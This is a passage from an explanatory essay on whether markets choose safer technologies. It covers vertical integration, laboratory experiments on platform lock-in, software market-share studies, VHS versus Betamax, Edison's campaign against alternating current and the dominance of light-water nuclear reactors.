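Competition favours safety in Tsoy's model because firms win customers by preventing accidents that would raise their own costs. It works against safety in Gan's model, where four labs run a higher risk than three, because labs win the prize by arriving early and share the danger with their rivals.

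### What integration changes

An integrated firm keeps the gains from safety that separate companies would have to share. In Laufer and colleagues' example, a single company doing both jobs would choose a safety level of 1 without any regulation. An integrated firm may also bear more of the cost of accidents. Tsoy's provider escapes liability partly because it does not control how its customers use the model, but a company that sells the finished product can't claim that lack of control.

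In Tsoy's model, though, integration could raise or lower safety. With the numbers used above, a provider that kept all the savings might collect up to four times as much safety data. But if it owned all four firms, none of them would gain by taking customers from the others, and the safety target for the finished product could fall by about half. This is only a rough guide to a merger, because Tsoy's benchmark assumes that the firms coordinate safety spending and fees but still compete for sales.

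An integrated firm may also shut out another company's safer component. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, note that antitrust law and telecommunications regulation have long differed on whether a firm with considerable power in one market must open its platform to firms in a closely complementary market.

A platform owner benefits from good components, as described earlier, but it may still keep out a rival's safer one. Suppose the component would let the owner charge each user 2 units more and would spare bystanders 4 units of harm, but would also strengthen a competing platform, costing the owner 3 units per user. The owner will then keep it out.

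Security features can help a firm exclude others. Anderson reports that some printer makers added chips to check for genuine toner cartridges, and that the printers quietly lowered print quality if they found a competitor's. Microsoft's Passport let people log in to many websites with one password. Microsoft bundled it with services such as Hotmail, and it had 40 million users. It stored all their credit card details, which made it a huge target for attackers. Participating websites could not use their own login servers, even if those were safer.

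Integration may still be the best way to get some safety components made. *Open standards, closed standards or vertical integration?* (Rosero Abad, Bekkers and Raiteri) compared the histories of electric vehicles, game consoles, card payments and home computers. It found that open standards worked best when outside suppliers had enough incentive to make the products that go with a technology, such as charging stations for electric cars. When they didn't, one firm could get the market started by providing everything itself. Such markets tended to open up later, although the early leader usually stayed ahead.

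Rosero Abad and colleagues studied competition and adoption, not safety. If a component mainly protects bystanders, few customers will pay for it, so outside suppliers may have little reason to make it. The incumbent may then be the only firm able to provide it, and may choose not to unless it has to pay for the resulting accidents.

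## Laboratory experiments and market data on whether quality wins

The models above show how buyers can get stuck with a worse design, but not how often they do. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments, where they can decide which design is better, and in sales records, where they have to judge quality from reviews or features. In both, the better design wins more often than the models might suggest, at least when buyers can see that it is better.

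### Two platforms and four players

In 2009 Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan published what they believed was the first laboratory test of lock-in. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 participants played in groups of four and chose between two platforms. Each group can be thought of as two buyers and two sellers. Players earned more if more players from the other side chose the same platform, and usually less if the other player on their own side did.

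*Platform Selection in the Lab* (Heggedal and Helland, 2014) reprints the payoffs. In one version, each player earned 9 points per period, after an access fee, if all four chose the better platform, and 7 if all four chose the worse one. A player who moved alone to an empty platform earned 1. A group could get stuck on the worse platform because any player who switched alone would earn 6 points less.

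Hossain and Morgan usually gave the worse platform a head start by making it the only one available for the first five of 15 periods. Even so, in sixty runs "our subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform", according to their summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* When the better platform charged the higher fee, it gained users more slowly but still had 90% of them after four periods.

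Players risked fairly little by switching in this experiment. A player who moved alone lost 6 points in that period but would earn them back in three periods if the others followed. In a second version, the two platforms gave players 9 and 8 points, so a player who moved alone lost 7 points and would need seven periods to earn them back. Groups had only ten periods left when the better platform opened, so their success in this version is more impressive. But each player made up a quarter of the market, and few real buyers have that much influence.

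Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, extended the experiment to see when two platforms can coexist. Groups of four or eight people played four runs of 15 periods each (Kellogg Insight, *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*, 2012). The researchers expected half of the markets to tip to one platform, but nearly all did. Platforms coexisted only when each suited one type of player so well that the fit outweighed the difference in quality. A safer design might likewise keep part of a market if some buyers, such as hospitals, needed it much more than others did.

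Dylan Minor, one of the three researchers, wrote in strategy+business' *From Netscape to eHarmony* that they told participants which platform was superior. The superior platform won even when switching was costly and the other platform had a head start. Heggedal and Helland point out one exception. With one set of payoffs, the worse platform was the better choice for a player who had no idea what the others would do, and the superior platform got only about 50 to 60% of the market.

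Heggedal and Helland then showed that a smaller change could undo the result. They first repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment with 48 students in Oslo, who almost always settled on the better platform. For another 60 students, they raised a single payoff in each version of the game. In the first version, the payoff to a lone seller who met both buyers on the worse platform rose from 8 points to 19. Choosing that platform was already the seller's best response to the other players' choices, and the change didn't affect what anyone earned when all four players shared a platform. Standard theory therefore predicts that the change would make no difference.

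It made a very large difference. The table gives the better platform's average share of choices in the last of three runs, after the head start ended.

| Platform with the head start | Original payoffs | One payoff raised |
|---|---|---|
| Worse platform, with the higher fee | 93.1% | 23.5% |
| Worse platform, with the lower fee | 97.5% | 32.5% |
| Better platform | 99.4% | 51.0% |

Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat choices that had earned them many points before. The chance of being the only seller tempted sellers back to the worse platform, although this was bad for the group. When one seller earned 19 points there, the two buyers earned 2 each and the other seller earned 1, while all four could have earned 9 each.

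Players in these groups kept switching platforms, so the groups did not lock in to the worse one. In the last run, 27% of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. The head start still mattered. The first and third rows of the table use the same payoffs, and the better platform did worse in both columns when its rival had opened first. Hossain and Morgan had found no lasting effect from a head start.

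Heggedal and Helland interpret the raised payoff as the high profit a firm can make when it has little competition. The only supplier of parts for a less safe machine may have a similar reason to stay with it.

### Who goes first

In those experiments, players could switch back, and everyone knew which platform was better. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) tested Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model, in which switching is permanent and nobody knows how much the others want to switch.

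Participants played in pairs. Each privately drew a random number from 0 to 10 that measured how well the new platform suited them. If both stayed on the old platform, each earned 7. If both switched, each earned their number plus 2. If only one switched, the one who stayed earned 5, and the one who switched earned their number in one version of the game and half of it in the other. Each person could switch immediately or wait to see what the other did.

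Suppose someone draws a 6 in the first version. In theory, the other person will follow if their own number is above 3, which has a 70% chance. Switching first pays 8 if the other person follows and 6 otherwise, an average of 7.4. Waiting pays 8 if the other person switches first, which has a 40% chance, and 7 otherwise. That also averages 7.4, so people should switch first only if their number is above 6. Two people who both draw 5.5 will wait and earn 7 each, instead of the 7.5 each could have earned by switching together.

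Across 1,913 games, people were very willing to follow but less willing to lead. Among those the theory predicted would wait and then copy the other person, about nine in ten switched after the other person switched, and more than nine in ten stayed if the other person had stayed. When people with numbers above 7 risked nothing by switching alone, 92% switched first. When switching alone paid only half their number, 71% did, although the theory predicted that nearly all would.

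A safer standard may therefore need someone who can manage as its only user for a while, perhaps a large firm or a government that buys a lot of equipment.

Heggedal and colleagues also ran a session with 20 people who could tell each other which platform they meant to choose. Pairs who sent the same message earned 95% of the maximum, against 89% for comparable pairs who couldn't communicate. Subsidies looked less useful because, by the researchers' calculations, each unit spent on rewarding joint switches or insuring people who switched alone would raise the players' earnings by less than one unit. That calculation leaves out benefits to anyone else, so a subsidy for a safer design could still be worthwhile if it also prevented harm to bystanders.

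Outside the laboratory, buyers may have little idea how many others will join. In *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations*, Boudreau (2021) tested how much their expectations matter during the launch of a real platform, which an American university had set up for students and graduates to design internet-connected products together. Over 60 working days, 16,349 people received an emailed invitation to join. Some emails, chosen at random, gave a forecast of 2,500, 10,000 or 25,000 users within the year. Some also gave the current number of users.

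About 5% of people signed up. The forecast of 2,500 users led to fewer sign-ups than no forecast. Higher forecasts led to more sign-ups than the low one, but not measurably more than no forecast. Once the emails could report more than 1,000 existing users, forecasts no longer had a detectable effect.

Boudreau's results support the idea that low expectations can hold back a new product. If the makers of a new safety technology expect few users in the first year, they may have to choose between saying so and attracting more users. But the experiment had only one platform, so it can't show whether a good platform would beat an established rival.

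### Nineteen kinds of computer product

In *Does Quality Win?*, Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2009) looked for lock-in using market shares from 19 categories of personal-computer products, mostly software, in the 1980s and 1990s. Two trained raters scored each product's quality from 2 to 10 based on the wording of magazine reviews. Tellis and colleagues measured each product's network by its market share over the previous three years, because they estimated that people replaced or upgraded software about that often.

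Leadership changed hands frequently, and the average leader lasted 3.8 years. A product usually took the lead in market share a few years after it took the lead in quality:

| Product and the rival it overtook | Lead in quality | Lead in market share |
|---|---|---|
| WordPerfect over WordStar | 1985 | 1989 |
| Quicken over Managing Your Money | 1988 | 1990 |
| Excel over Lotus | 1989 | 1993 |
| Word over WordPerfect | 1991 | 1993 |

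One product overtook another in market share 34 times. In 23 of these cases, it had also overtaken the other in quality that year or in the preceding years. In another seven, it was already the better product. Reviewers might have favoured popular products, so Tellis and colleagues tested whether market share predicted later review scores. It didn't, but review scores did predict later market share.

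In 18 other cases, one product overtook another in quality but did not overtake it in market share. In eight of these, the product that became better already had the larger share, so they don't count against the idea that quality wins. Four may be due to gaps in the data. The other six involved small brands or very brief leads in quality. Tellis and colleagues don't treat these as evidence of lock-in, but under lock-in we would expect a better small brand to fail to grow.

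### How many buyers need to judge quality

Tellis and colleagues argue that network effects can help the better product. If some buyers judge quality for themselves and others copy their colleagues, the careful buyers' choices spread, and the better product gains buyers faster than if the others chose at random. Their regression across all 19 categories is consistent with this, since quality raised market share more for products with larger networks.

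But they also describe two situations in which the market fails. If buyers care only about what other people use, the product with the early lead wins, whatever its quality. If buyers pay attention to neither quality nor popularity, perhaps because information costs too much, the first product wins when switching is costly, and good and bad products get equal shares when it isn't.

The outcome therefore depends on how many buyers judge quality. Suppose all buyers replace their product at the same time, every few years. Some judge quality and always choose the better product, while each of the others copies the majority of three colleagues picked at random. All the copiers start with the worse product. If half the buyers judge quality, the better product's share rises from 50% to 75%, then 92%, then 99%. If only one in ten do, its share levels off at about 17%.

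In this example, the better product takes over if more than one in nine buyers judge quality, so a small group of experts could be enough. But if the copiers followed the majority of the whole market instead of three colleagues, more than half of all buyers would have to judge quality. Stronger network effects could also raise the threshold, because they give people more reason to care about the whole market. Even one in nine may be hard to reach for safety if only specialists can tell which of two designs is safer.

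### Products that never reached the market

Tellis and colleagues could study only products that reached the market. Ratchford (2009) points out in *Quality May Not Win* that companies may never develop a better product if they think network effects will defeat it. The data are therefore biased towards finding that quality wins, by an unknown amount.

Ratchford also notes that suppliers can reduce the disadvantage of a small network. For example, Microsoft made Excel compatible with Lotus, and computer makers sold new machines with software preinstalled. Such help may explain some of the changes in leadership, and suggests that a better product without it could still fail. Tellis and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that Microsoft Money never overtook Quicken despite Microsoft's control of Windows. But they also say that personal finance software probably has the weakest network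 effects of any category they studied, since users rarely exchange files.

Operating systems probably have the strongest network effects. Ratchford observes that Windows and its predecessor DOS had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than Macintosh or Linux. Tellis and colleagues treated PC and Macintosh products as separate markets, so their data do not cover competition between the two. They found that Windows replaced DOS within two years of surpassing it in quality, but Microsoft owned both, and Windows could run DOS programs.

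In a commentary printed with Ratchford's, Steven Shugan warned companies against concluding they can safely take their time. Each new product raises the standard the next one must meet. The graphics-card maker 3dfx, once the leader in its market, went bankrupt after releasing a new generation of cards several months late. The software companies Anderson described, which ship first and add security later, are trying to avoid such delays.

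The balance between quality and network effects may also change as a product ages. Gretz and Basuroy examined this for video-game consoles in *Why Quality May Not Always Win* (2013), treating each console generation as having its own life cycle. Averaging results over many years, as Tellis and colleagues did, can hide such changes.

### VHS and Betamax

People often cite the contest between VHS and Betamax as a case where the worse design won. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom reconstructed it from company records, trade reports and production figures in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (1992). Sony launched Betamax in Japan in spring 1975, and JVC launched VHS there in October 1976. Both machines were based on the U-Matic, an earlier Sony recorder for schools and businesses, and were similar in cost and performance. The most obvious difference was recording time, which was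 one hour on the first Betamax and two hours on the first VHS machine.

Sony knew it needed partners but was not very good at recruiting them. It showed Betamax to the American company RCA in September 1974, and to JVC and its parent Matsushita that December. By then Sony was already preparing its factory, so any change to the design would be expensive. RCA had tested its own recorder with 200 customers and decided that a successful machine had to record for at least two hours. Matsushita also doubted that Betamax's one hour was enough.

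Hitachi asked for a Betamax licence in July 1975. Sony refused, saying the machine was not ready, though it also seems to have cared more about winning over Matsushita. Hitachi would have needed Sony to build complete machines for Hitachi to sell under its own name, which Sony didn't want to do. JVC was willing to do so and also let partners help develop the format. Hitachi chose VHS that December, and Sharp and Mitsubishi followed in 1976. Japan's trade ministry suggested that JVC adopt Betamax or negotiate a common standard, but the companies couldn't agree.

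In February 1977, RCA asked Matsushita for a recorder that could tape a football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem and extended the recording time to four hours in two months. JVC's staff objected because the change reduced picture quality. Sony had just reached two hours and did not offer more than four until March 1979. Several other American brands joined the VHS group in 1977 because they expected RCA's choice to become the standard.

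Matsushita also had the factories to meet this demand. In 1978, the VHS companies could make 126,000 machines a month and the Betamax companies 65,000. Zenith, Sony's American partner, was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita. By 1983–84, the VHS group had 40 companies and the Betamax group 12.

| Year | Betamax machines made | VHS machines made | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
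| 1976 | 175,000 | 110,000 | 61% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 878,000 | 40% |
| 1980 | 1,489,000 | 2,922,000 | 34% |
| 1982 | 3,717,000 | 9,417,000 | 28% |
| 1984 | 6,042,000 | 23,464,000 | 20% |
| 1986 | 1,106,000 | 29,553,000 | 4% |

Betamax production grew every year until 1984, even as its market share fell. Film rental probably didn't cause the initial decline in share. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American video recorder owners had bought no pre-recorded tapes, and most people used their recorders to tape television programmes. Blank tapes were easy to find for either format.

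Rental mattered more in the 1980s. RCA had given away two films with each machine in 1978 and formed an alliance with Magnetic Video, the first company to sell feature films on cassette. By 1980, VHS brought in an estimated 70 to 90% of American cassette dealers' revenue. Tape sales and rentals then doubled every year from 1982 to 1986. Shops stocked more VHS films because more people owned VHS machines, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS. Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS would probably have won without rental, but that rental removed Betamax's chance of surviving as a second format.

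### Whether Betamax was better

Betamax may have had a better picture than VHS, though Cusumano and colleagues conclude only that the VHS picture was not superior and that "the truth may indeed have been the opposite". Sony was also first with many features, including wireless remote control and high-fidelity sound, but its rivals usually caught up within months. VHS had a longer-lasting advantage in recording time, and Liebowitz and Margolis attribute its success to this. Betamax was therefore probably not the better product for many buyers.

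The contest is therefore a poor example of a market choosing the worse design. The makers of VHS got ahead by offering longer recordings, recruiting more partners and building more factories, not by chance, as can happen in Arthur's model.

Once VHS was ahead, though, its lead helped it greatly. Sangin Park estimated in 2004 that its network advantage accounted for 70.3 to 86.8% of the logarithm of the ratio of VHS sales to Betamax sales. For example, if VHS outsold Betamax by four to one, the network advantage alone would produce a ratio of about 2.7 to 3.3. Hiroshi Ohashi's 2003 study of the American market from 1978 to 1986 also found that network effects were important.

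Quality may explain more than the 13 to 30% remaining in Park's estimate, because longer recording time helped VHS get its early users and partners, and those users then formed part of its network advantage. A modest difference in quality can thus have a large effect if it appears before the market tips. A safety advantage could work the same way, but only if buyers or manufacturers noticed it early and cared about it.

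### Replacing quality with safety

None of these studies isolates safety, counts accidents or measures harm to other people. The magazine reviewers judged software on qualities such as speed, reliability and ease of use, most of which buyers could notice for themselves. In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, players knew each platform's payoffs and kept everything they earned.

An experiment could resemble real safety decisions more closely if the worse platform had a small, hidden chance of a large loss. A 1% chance per period of costing each player 200 points, for example, would reduce that platform's average payoff by 2 points per period. Over ten periods, about 90% of groups that stayed on it would see no loss, so they would have little reason to leave unless somebody told them about the risk.

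The better platform would have a harder time winning if part of its benefit was preventing harm to people outside the group. If 3 of its 9 points went to those outsiders, players would earn 6 points there and 7 on the worse platform. Good coordination would then lead them to the worse platform, as in the earlier example of a unanimous vote.

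## Electric current and nuclear reactors

Two well-known engineering contests did involve safety. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's company sold direct current and attacked the rival system, alternating current, as deadly. In the 1960s American power companies settled on one type of nuclear reactor, although some engineers thought other types would be safer.

### Why direct current stayed near the power station

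Direct current flows through a wire in one direction, while alternating current repeatedly reverses direction. Edison's company began supplying New York with direct current in 1882, at about 110 volts and mainly for indoor lamps. The industrialist George Westinghouse introduced a rival alternating-current system in 1886. The two systems were hard to combine, partly because equipment such as Edison's electricity meter worked only with direct current.

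A wire carries power equal to the voltage times the current, but it loses power equal to its resistance times the square of the current. Suppose a station sends 10,000 watts through a wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms. At 100 volts, the current is 100 amperes and the wire loses 1,000 watts, or 10% of the power. At 1,000 volts, the current is 10 amperes and the wire loses 10 watts, so it could be 100 times as long before it lost 10%.

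A household lamp can't use 1,000 volts, so the voltage has to come down again near the customer. A transformer does this cheaply for alternating current but doesn't work with direct current. Edison therefore had to send out electricity at roughly the voltage his lamps used. McKenzie (2018) writes in *AC/DC lessons* that Edison's power stations had to be within about a kilometre of their customers. Thicker wires would have wasted less electricity, but copper was expensive and its price was rising.

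The same difference in voltage made the two systems dangerous in different ways. Edison's wires could give a painful shock or start a fire, but 110 volts seldom kills. Alternating-current systems used a much higher voltage in the street, and homes received about 100 volts only as long as the transformer worked. Elihu Thomson, whose company Thomson-Houston also made alternating-current equipment, was worried enough about the risk to homes that he held back household installations until he had a safer transformer.

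### The deaths in New York

The most dangerous wires in New York mostly fed arc lamps, which lit streets with a continuous spark and needed more than 3,000 volts. By the end of 1887, Manhattan had alternating-current lines of up to 6,000 volts hanging among its telephone, telegraph and alarm wires. The insulation was poor and wore away in the weather. About a third of the wires belonged to defunct companies, and these decayed and damaged the others.

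On 15 April 1888, a broken telegraph wire that was touching a lighting company's line killed a fifteen-year-old boy. A clerk died two weeks later, and in May a lineman died while cutting a line. Rutgers University, which publishes Edison's papers, counts at least five more deaths from the city's high-voltage lines in the last four months of 1889.

The boy had bought nothing from the company whose current killed him, so his death was an external harm. The line belonged to the United States Illuminating Company, which ran arc lamps, rather than to Westinghouse's indoor lighting system.

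Chicago and most European cities made companies bury high-voltage lines. New York tried to, but the telegraph company Western Union got a court order to stop it. The United States Illuminating Company also went to court, insisting its lines were perfectly safe. Much of the danger therefore came from how companies had installed alternating current, and a city could reduce the danger without choosing between alternating and direct current.

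### Edison's campaign

Edison's fear of alternating current was at least partly sincere. In a private letter to a colleague in November 1886, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. He had little reason to exaggerate in such a letter. According to Rutgers University's account, he genuinely believed that alternating current did more damage to living tissue and that no high-voltage wire belonged in a public street. Later research partly supports the first belief. At the frequencies used in homes, alternating current can disturb the heart at lower levels than direct current.

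But the company made safety a public issue only once it was losing business. National Geographic's *Edison and Tesla* (2016) describes the newspaper stories the company encouraged as a response to its falling market share. In February 1888, the company sent newspapers and its rivals' customers an 84-page pamphlet that described deaths from alternating current and warned that anyone who bought a competitor's equipment might lose a patent case.

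That June an electrical engineer named Harold Brown began his own campaign against alternating current, with technical help from Edison's company. Brown killed animals in public with both currents to show that alternating current was more dangerous. Edison's laboratory ran similar tests on dozens of stray dogs, which it bought from local boys for 25 cents each, and later on calves and a horse, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Edison vs. Westinghouse*. Some of this work answered requests from an animal welfare society that wanted a humane way to kill strays and a New York commission that was looking for an alternative to hanging.

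These tests could show only how much harm a shock does to an animal wired to a generator. Expected harm also depends on how often people get shocks, which in New York had more to do with bad insulation and crowded poles than with the type of current.

The electric chair grew out of the same search for an alternative to hanging. In November 1887 a Buffalo dentist, Alfred Southwick, asked Edison which current would kill most reliably. Edison opposed the death penalty and at first declined to help. When Southwick persisted, Edison recommended alternating-current machines and named Westinghouse as their main manufacturer. Westinghouse refused to sell generators for executions, but Brown, whom the state had hired to build the chair, got some anyway. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Edison was secretly paying Brown. Rutgers University says that Edison's lighting companies helped Brown get the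 generators, but that Edison himself did not.

Westinghouse put $100,000 towards the appeal of William Kemmler, the first man sentenced to the electric chair, but the appeal failed. Edison had told a reporter that electricity would kill a man in a ten-thousandth of a second. When the state executed Kemmler on 6 August 1890, he was still breathing after 17 seconds of current, and the executioners had to turn it on again. The well-known electrocution of Topsy, a circus elephant, happened in 1903 and played no part in the contest.

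Brown and Edison's company also pressed for laws that would severely limit alternating-current voltages. In the example above, a limit of 300 volts would let the wire be nine times as long as at 100 volts, instead of 100 times. This would have removed most of the reason to use alternating current without affecting Edison's system, which already ran at 110 volts. Requiring companies to bury or properly insulate their lines would have addressed the same deaths and still let alternating current compete.

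### How alternating current won

The campaign didn't stop alternating current from spreading. At the end of 1887 Westinghouse had 68 power stations and Edison had 121. By 1890 Westinghouse led by 323 to 202, according to *A.C. v.s. D.C*, in which the industrial software company AVEVA retells a published history. Westinghouse's total grew almost fivefold during the worst of the publicity, while Edison's grew by about two-thirds. Alternating current might have spread even faster without the campaign, but there is no way to check.

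The customers were mostly new utilities and town governments comparing bids, and alternating current was cheaper to build and run. Many had no real choice. The president of Edison's company warned that the company could not do business in small towns with direct current alone. The Roots of Progress' *Why AC won the Electricity Wars* concludes that physics and economics had doomed direct current from the start. The Edison scholars at Rutgers University are more cautious, noting that alternating current's advantages were less obvious then than they seem now.

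Edison's company eventually adopted alternating current. One of its engineers had recommended it in a confidential report as early as 1886, and the company held an option on a good transformer patent, but Edison opposed the change. The company made the switch in 1892 by merging with Thomson-Houston, which already made alternating-current equipment. The merged firm, General Electric, controlled about three-quarters of the American electrical business, and Edison left the industry.

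The merger may also have improved safety. Thomson had developed a lightning arrester for high-voltage lines and a switch that shut the system down in a power surge, which Westinghouse's system lacked. General Electric therefore began with an engineer who had taken the dangers of alternating current seriously and had still chosen to build systems that used it.

Cities already had many direct-current lamps, motors and meters. They did not have to scrap this equipment because the rotary converter, a spinning machine that turns alternating current into direct current, served as a gateway between the two systems. A utility could build one large power station, send out alternating current at high voltage, and convert it at a substation for the old direct-current network. In *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, David and Bunn (1991) trace how this machine affected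 the spread of alternating current and the removal of direct current between 1890 and 1910. They first published the argument in English in 1988.

With the converter, owners of direct-current networks could keep them but no longer had a reason to build more direct-current power stations. After that, direct current could only shrink, although New York's last direct-current service didn't close until 2007. The arrangement had a safety advantage, since customers in the old districts kept their low voltage.

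The deaths of 1889 forced New York's electric companies to retrofit their lines with safer wiring, and Westinghouse's engineers improved the insulation. This didn't happen until people had died, even though other cities had already shown what to do, and that delay is a more serious failure than the choice of alternating current.

### Whether direct current was the safer design

Edison's system owed most of its safety to its low voltage. Direct current at several thousand volts is deadly too. Engineers now use it to send power over very long distances, and GE, the company that grew out of Edison's, has built equipment for such lines. In the 1880s low voltage and direct current were paired only because nobody had a cheap way to change the voltage of direct current.

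A fair comparison also has to look at the two systems doing the same job. Both could light an office in the centre of a city, where Edison's was almost certainly safer than overhead wires at 6,000 volts and probably safer, by a much smaller margin, than buried alternating-current lines. But a direct-current city needed a coal-burning power station every kilometre or two, and McKenzie calls these expensive, dirty and noisy. Direct current could not light small towns at all, so people there would have kept their gas and oil lamps, which also start fires.

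So the more useful technology won, and it was not clearly the more dangerous one. For several years companies installed it dangerously because the people at risk were not the people paying for it.

The episode also shows why an incumbent's safety warnings are hard to judge. Edison's company and the United States Illuminating Company both had commercial motives, but only Edison's company was right about the hazard. Knowing who profits from a warning doesn't reveal whether it is true. The proposed remedy is more useful evidence. A company that mainly wants to reduce deaths should accept any measure that does so, even one that leaves its competitor in business. Edison supported city oversight of utilities, which would have passed this test, but a low limit on alternating-current voltage would not have.

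### Light water, heavy water and gas graphite

When a uranium atom splits, it gives off heat and neutrons, and the neutrons can split more atoms. Most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons so that they are more likely to split uranium. A coolant carries away the heat, which makes steam to drive a turbine.

| Reactor type | Moderator | Coolant | Typical fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
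| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | Natural or enriched uranium |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and makes up about one part in 5,000 of natural water. It absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a heavy water reactor can run on unenriched uranium. Canada's Candu is the best-known example. Light water reactors, which use ordinary water, need enriched uranium, which the United States could already make because of its weapons programme. Of the two types of light water reactor, the boiling water reactor makes steam directly in the core, while the pressurised water reactor keeps the core water from boiling and makes steam in a separate loop.

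Light water reactors now dominate the world market. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) argues that they do because they had a head start, even though many considered them inferior.

### How a submarine reactor became the standard

The head start came from the US Navy. A diesel submarine can't stay under for long because its engine needs air, but a reactor needs none. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's reactor programme, chose pressurised water before studies of other types were complete. The navy also built a submarine with a sodium-cooled reactor, the *Seawolf*. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the sodium reactor had better characteristics on paper but was less reliable, so some evidence supported the choice of pressurised water for submarines.

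Cowan argues that the Soviet Union's first atomic bomb test, in 1949, made the American government hurry to show that it also led in civilian nuclear power. The quickest way was to adapt an existing reactor. Rickover had been working on one for an aircraft carrier, and when that project was in doubt, he offered to use the work for a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency in charge of nuclear power, wanted to do more research first, but others in the government overruled it.

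Nobody yet had good evidence about which type of reactor would produce the cheapest electricity. A set of studies from 1954 estimated the cost per kilowatt-hour at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) for a boiling water reactor, 6.5 for a fast breeder, 6.8 for a pressurised water reactor, and 10.3 for a sodium-cooled graphite reactor. The engineer who summarised them warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

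The two companies with navy experience, Westinghouse and General Electric, soon led the industry. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, and the two firms had finished or begun eight power reactors in America and Europe. In 1963 General Electric began offering complete power stations at a fixed price, and Westinghouse followed. The first of these, at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, was expected to generate electricity for 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier.

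Both companies lost a lot of money on these plants. Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a design to act this way, paying the first users and recovering the money later. Over the next year and a half, utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price, according to *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the US Department of Energy (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016).

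Cowan also describes how Europe and America persuaded each other that light water was good. France had developed its own gas graphite reactor and hoped the rest of Europe would adopt it, but American subsidies for European projects applied only to types tested in the United States, which favoured light water. When European utilities gave up gas graphite, American buyers took it as evidence for light water. Europeans in turn drew confidence from the rush of American orders, though neither group had much experience of large plants.

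The buyers had almost no operating results to judge by. In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. Gillespie and colleagues report that about 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek started up in late 1969.

Cowan thinks experience then made light water harder to beat. He cites an estimate that building the first plant lowers the cost of later ones by 12%, and building the second lowers it by another 4%. A newcomer would have to make up that difference to compete. But Gillespie and colleagues found that the real cost of American plants rose by an average of 14% a year over this period, measured by when construction began. Plants took longer to build, partly because of design changes and new safety rules, though the data do not show how much each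 contributed. Learning may still have kept costs lower than they would otherwise have been, but it can't have made light water look cheap by 1975, when the orders stopped.

### Whether the losing reactors were safer

Cowan's safety comparison mostly concerns what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. Fission stops quickly, but the fuel keeps giving off heat for days. How fast it gets dangerously hot depends on power density, the amount of heat the core produces in a given volume. A light water core is compact and heats up much faster than a gas graphite core, which is large for its output and contains graphite that absorbs a lot of heat. If two cores give off the same heat after shutdown, but the larger one absorbs ten times as much for each degree it warms, it takes 50 minutes to reach a temperature that the smaller one reaches in five, so operators have time to find and fix many more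 faults.

The navy needed a reactor small enough for a submarine, so it chose a design with a high power density. Later buyers had plenty of room in their power stations on land, but the high power density made the design less forgiving for them.

Cowan also compares how the reactors contain pressure. A light water reactor puts the whole core inside one large steel vessel, and if that vessel burst, no safety system could be relied on to keep the fuel covered. A Candu puts its fuel in hundreds of separate tubes, so one tube can fail without exposing the rest of the core. But the tubes have many more joints and walls that can leak, so a Candu may have more small failures, though a lower chance of a very large one.

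These engineering arguments are about what could go wrong, not how often accidents happen. Chernobyl shows that a single design feature doesn't guarantee that a reactor is safe. The reactor that exploded there in 1986 had a graphite moderator and held its fuel in separate tubes, but it used ordinary water as coolant and became more reactive when that water boiled away. The meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 fit Cowan's concern better, since both involved light water reactors that lost cooling.

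Cowan's evidence on performance is firmer. He compared load factors, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it could produce running constantly at full power. In records up to 1987, heavy water reactors had higher load factors than light water reactors, though Cowan acknowledges that the figures don't adjust for differences in regulation. Counting each country equally raises the light water average considerably, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but the heavy water average is still higher. His cost estimates for a Candu's electricity also depend on who runs the reactor. The lower estimate assumes the higher load factor that the utility Ontario Hydro expected under its own management.

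A utility that owns a reactor cares about availability and cost, but most of the harm from a severe accident would fall on the reactor's neighbours. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 further reduced the owner's share of that harm by capping what it would have to pay after an accident, because manufacturers had refused to sell reactors without such a limit. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, the cap is $500 million, and a safer design cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The safer design is worth $500,000 a year to society but only $25,000 to the owner. The cap applied equally to all types of reactor, but it removed most of the owner's reward for choosing a safer one.

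The cap was worth about $14 billion to the industry through 2005, by the lowest estimate Gillespie and colleagues cite. The Atomic Energy Commission is known to have spent slightly less, $12.7 billion, on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972.

### The demonstration plants

Gillespie and colleagues give a simpler reason why light water won in America. The Atomic Energy Commission tried several types in experimental and demonstration plants, and light water worked best. The alternatives often failed badly:

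| Demonstration plant | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hallam, Nebraska | Sodium-cooled graphite | Equipment failed, and the commission gave up on the type in 1964 |
| Piqua, Ohio | Organic liquid | Started two years late, and the commission ended its support in 1963 |
| Fermi, Michigan | Fast breeder | Part of the core melted in 1966 |
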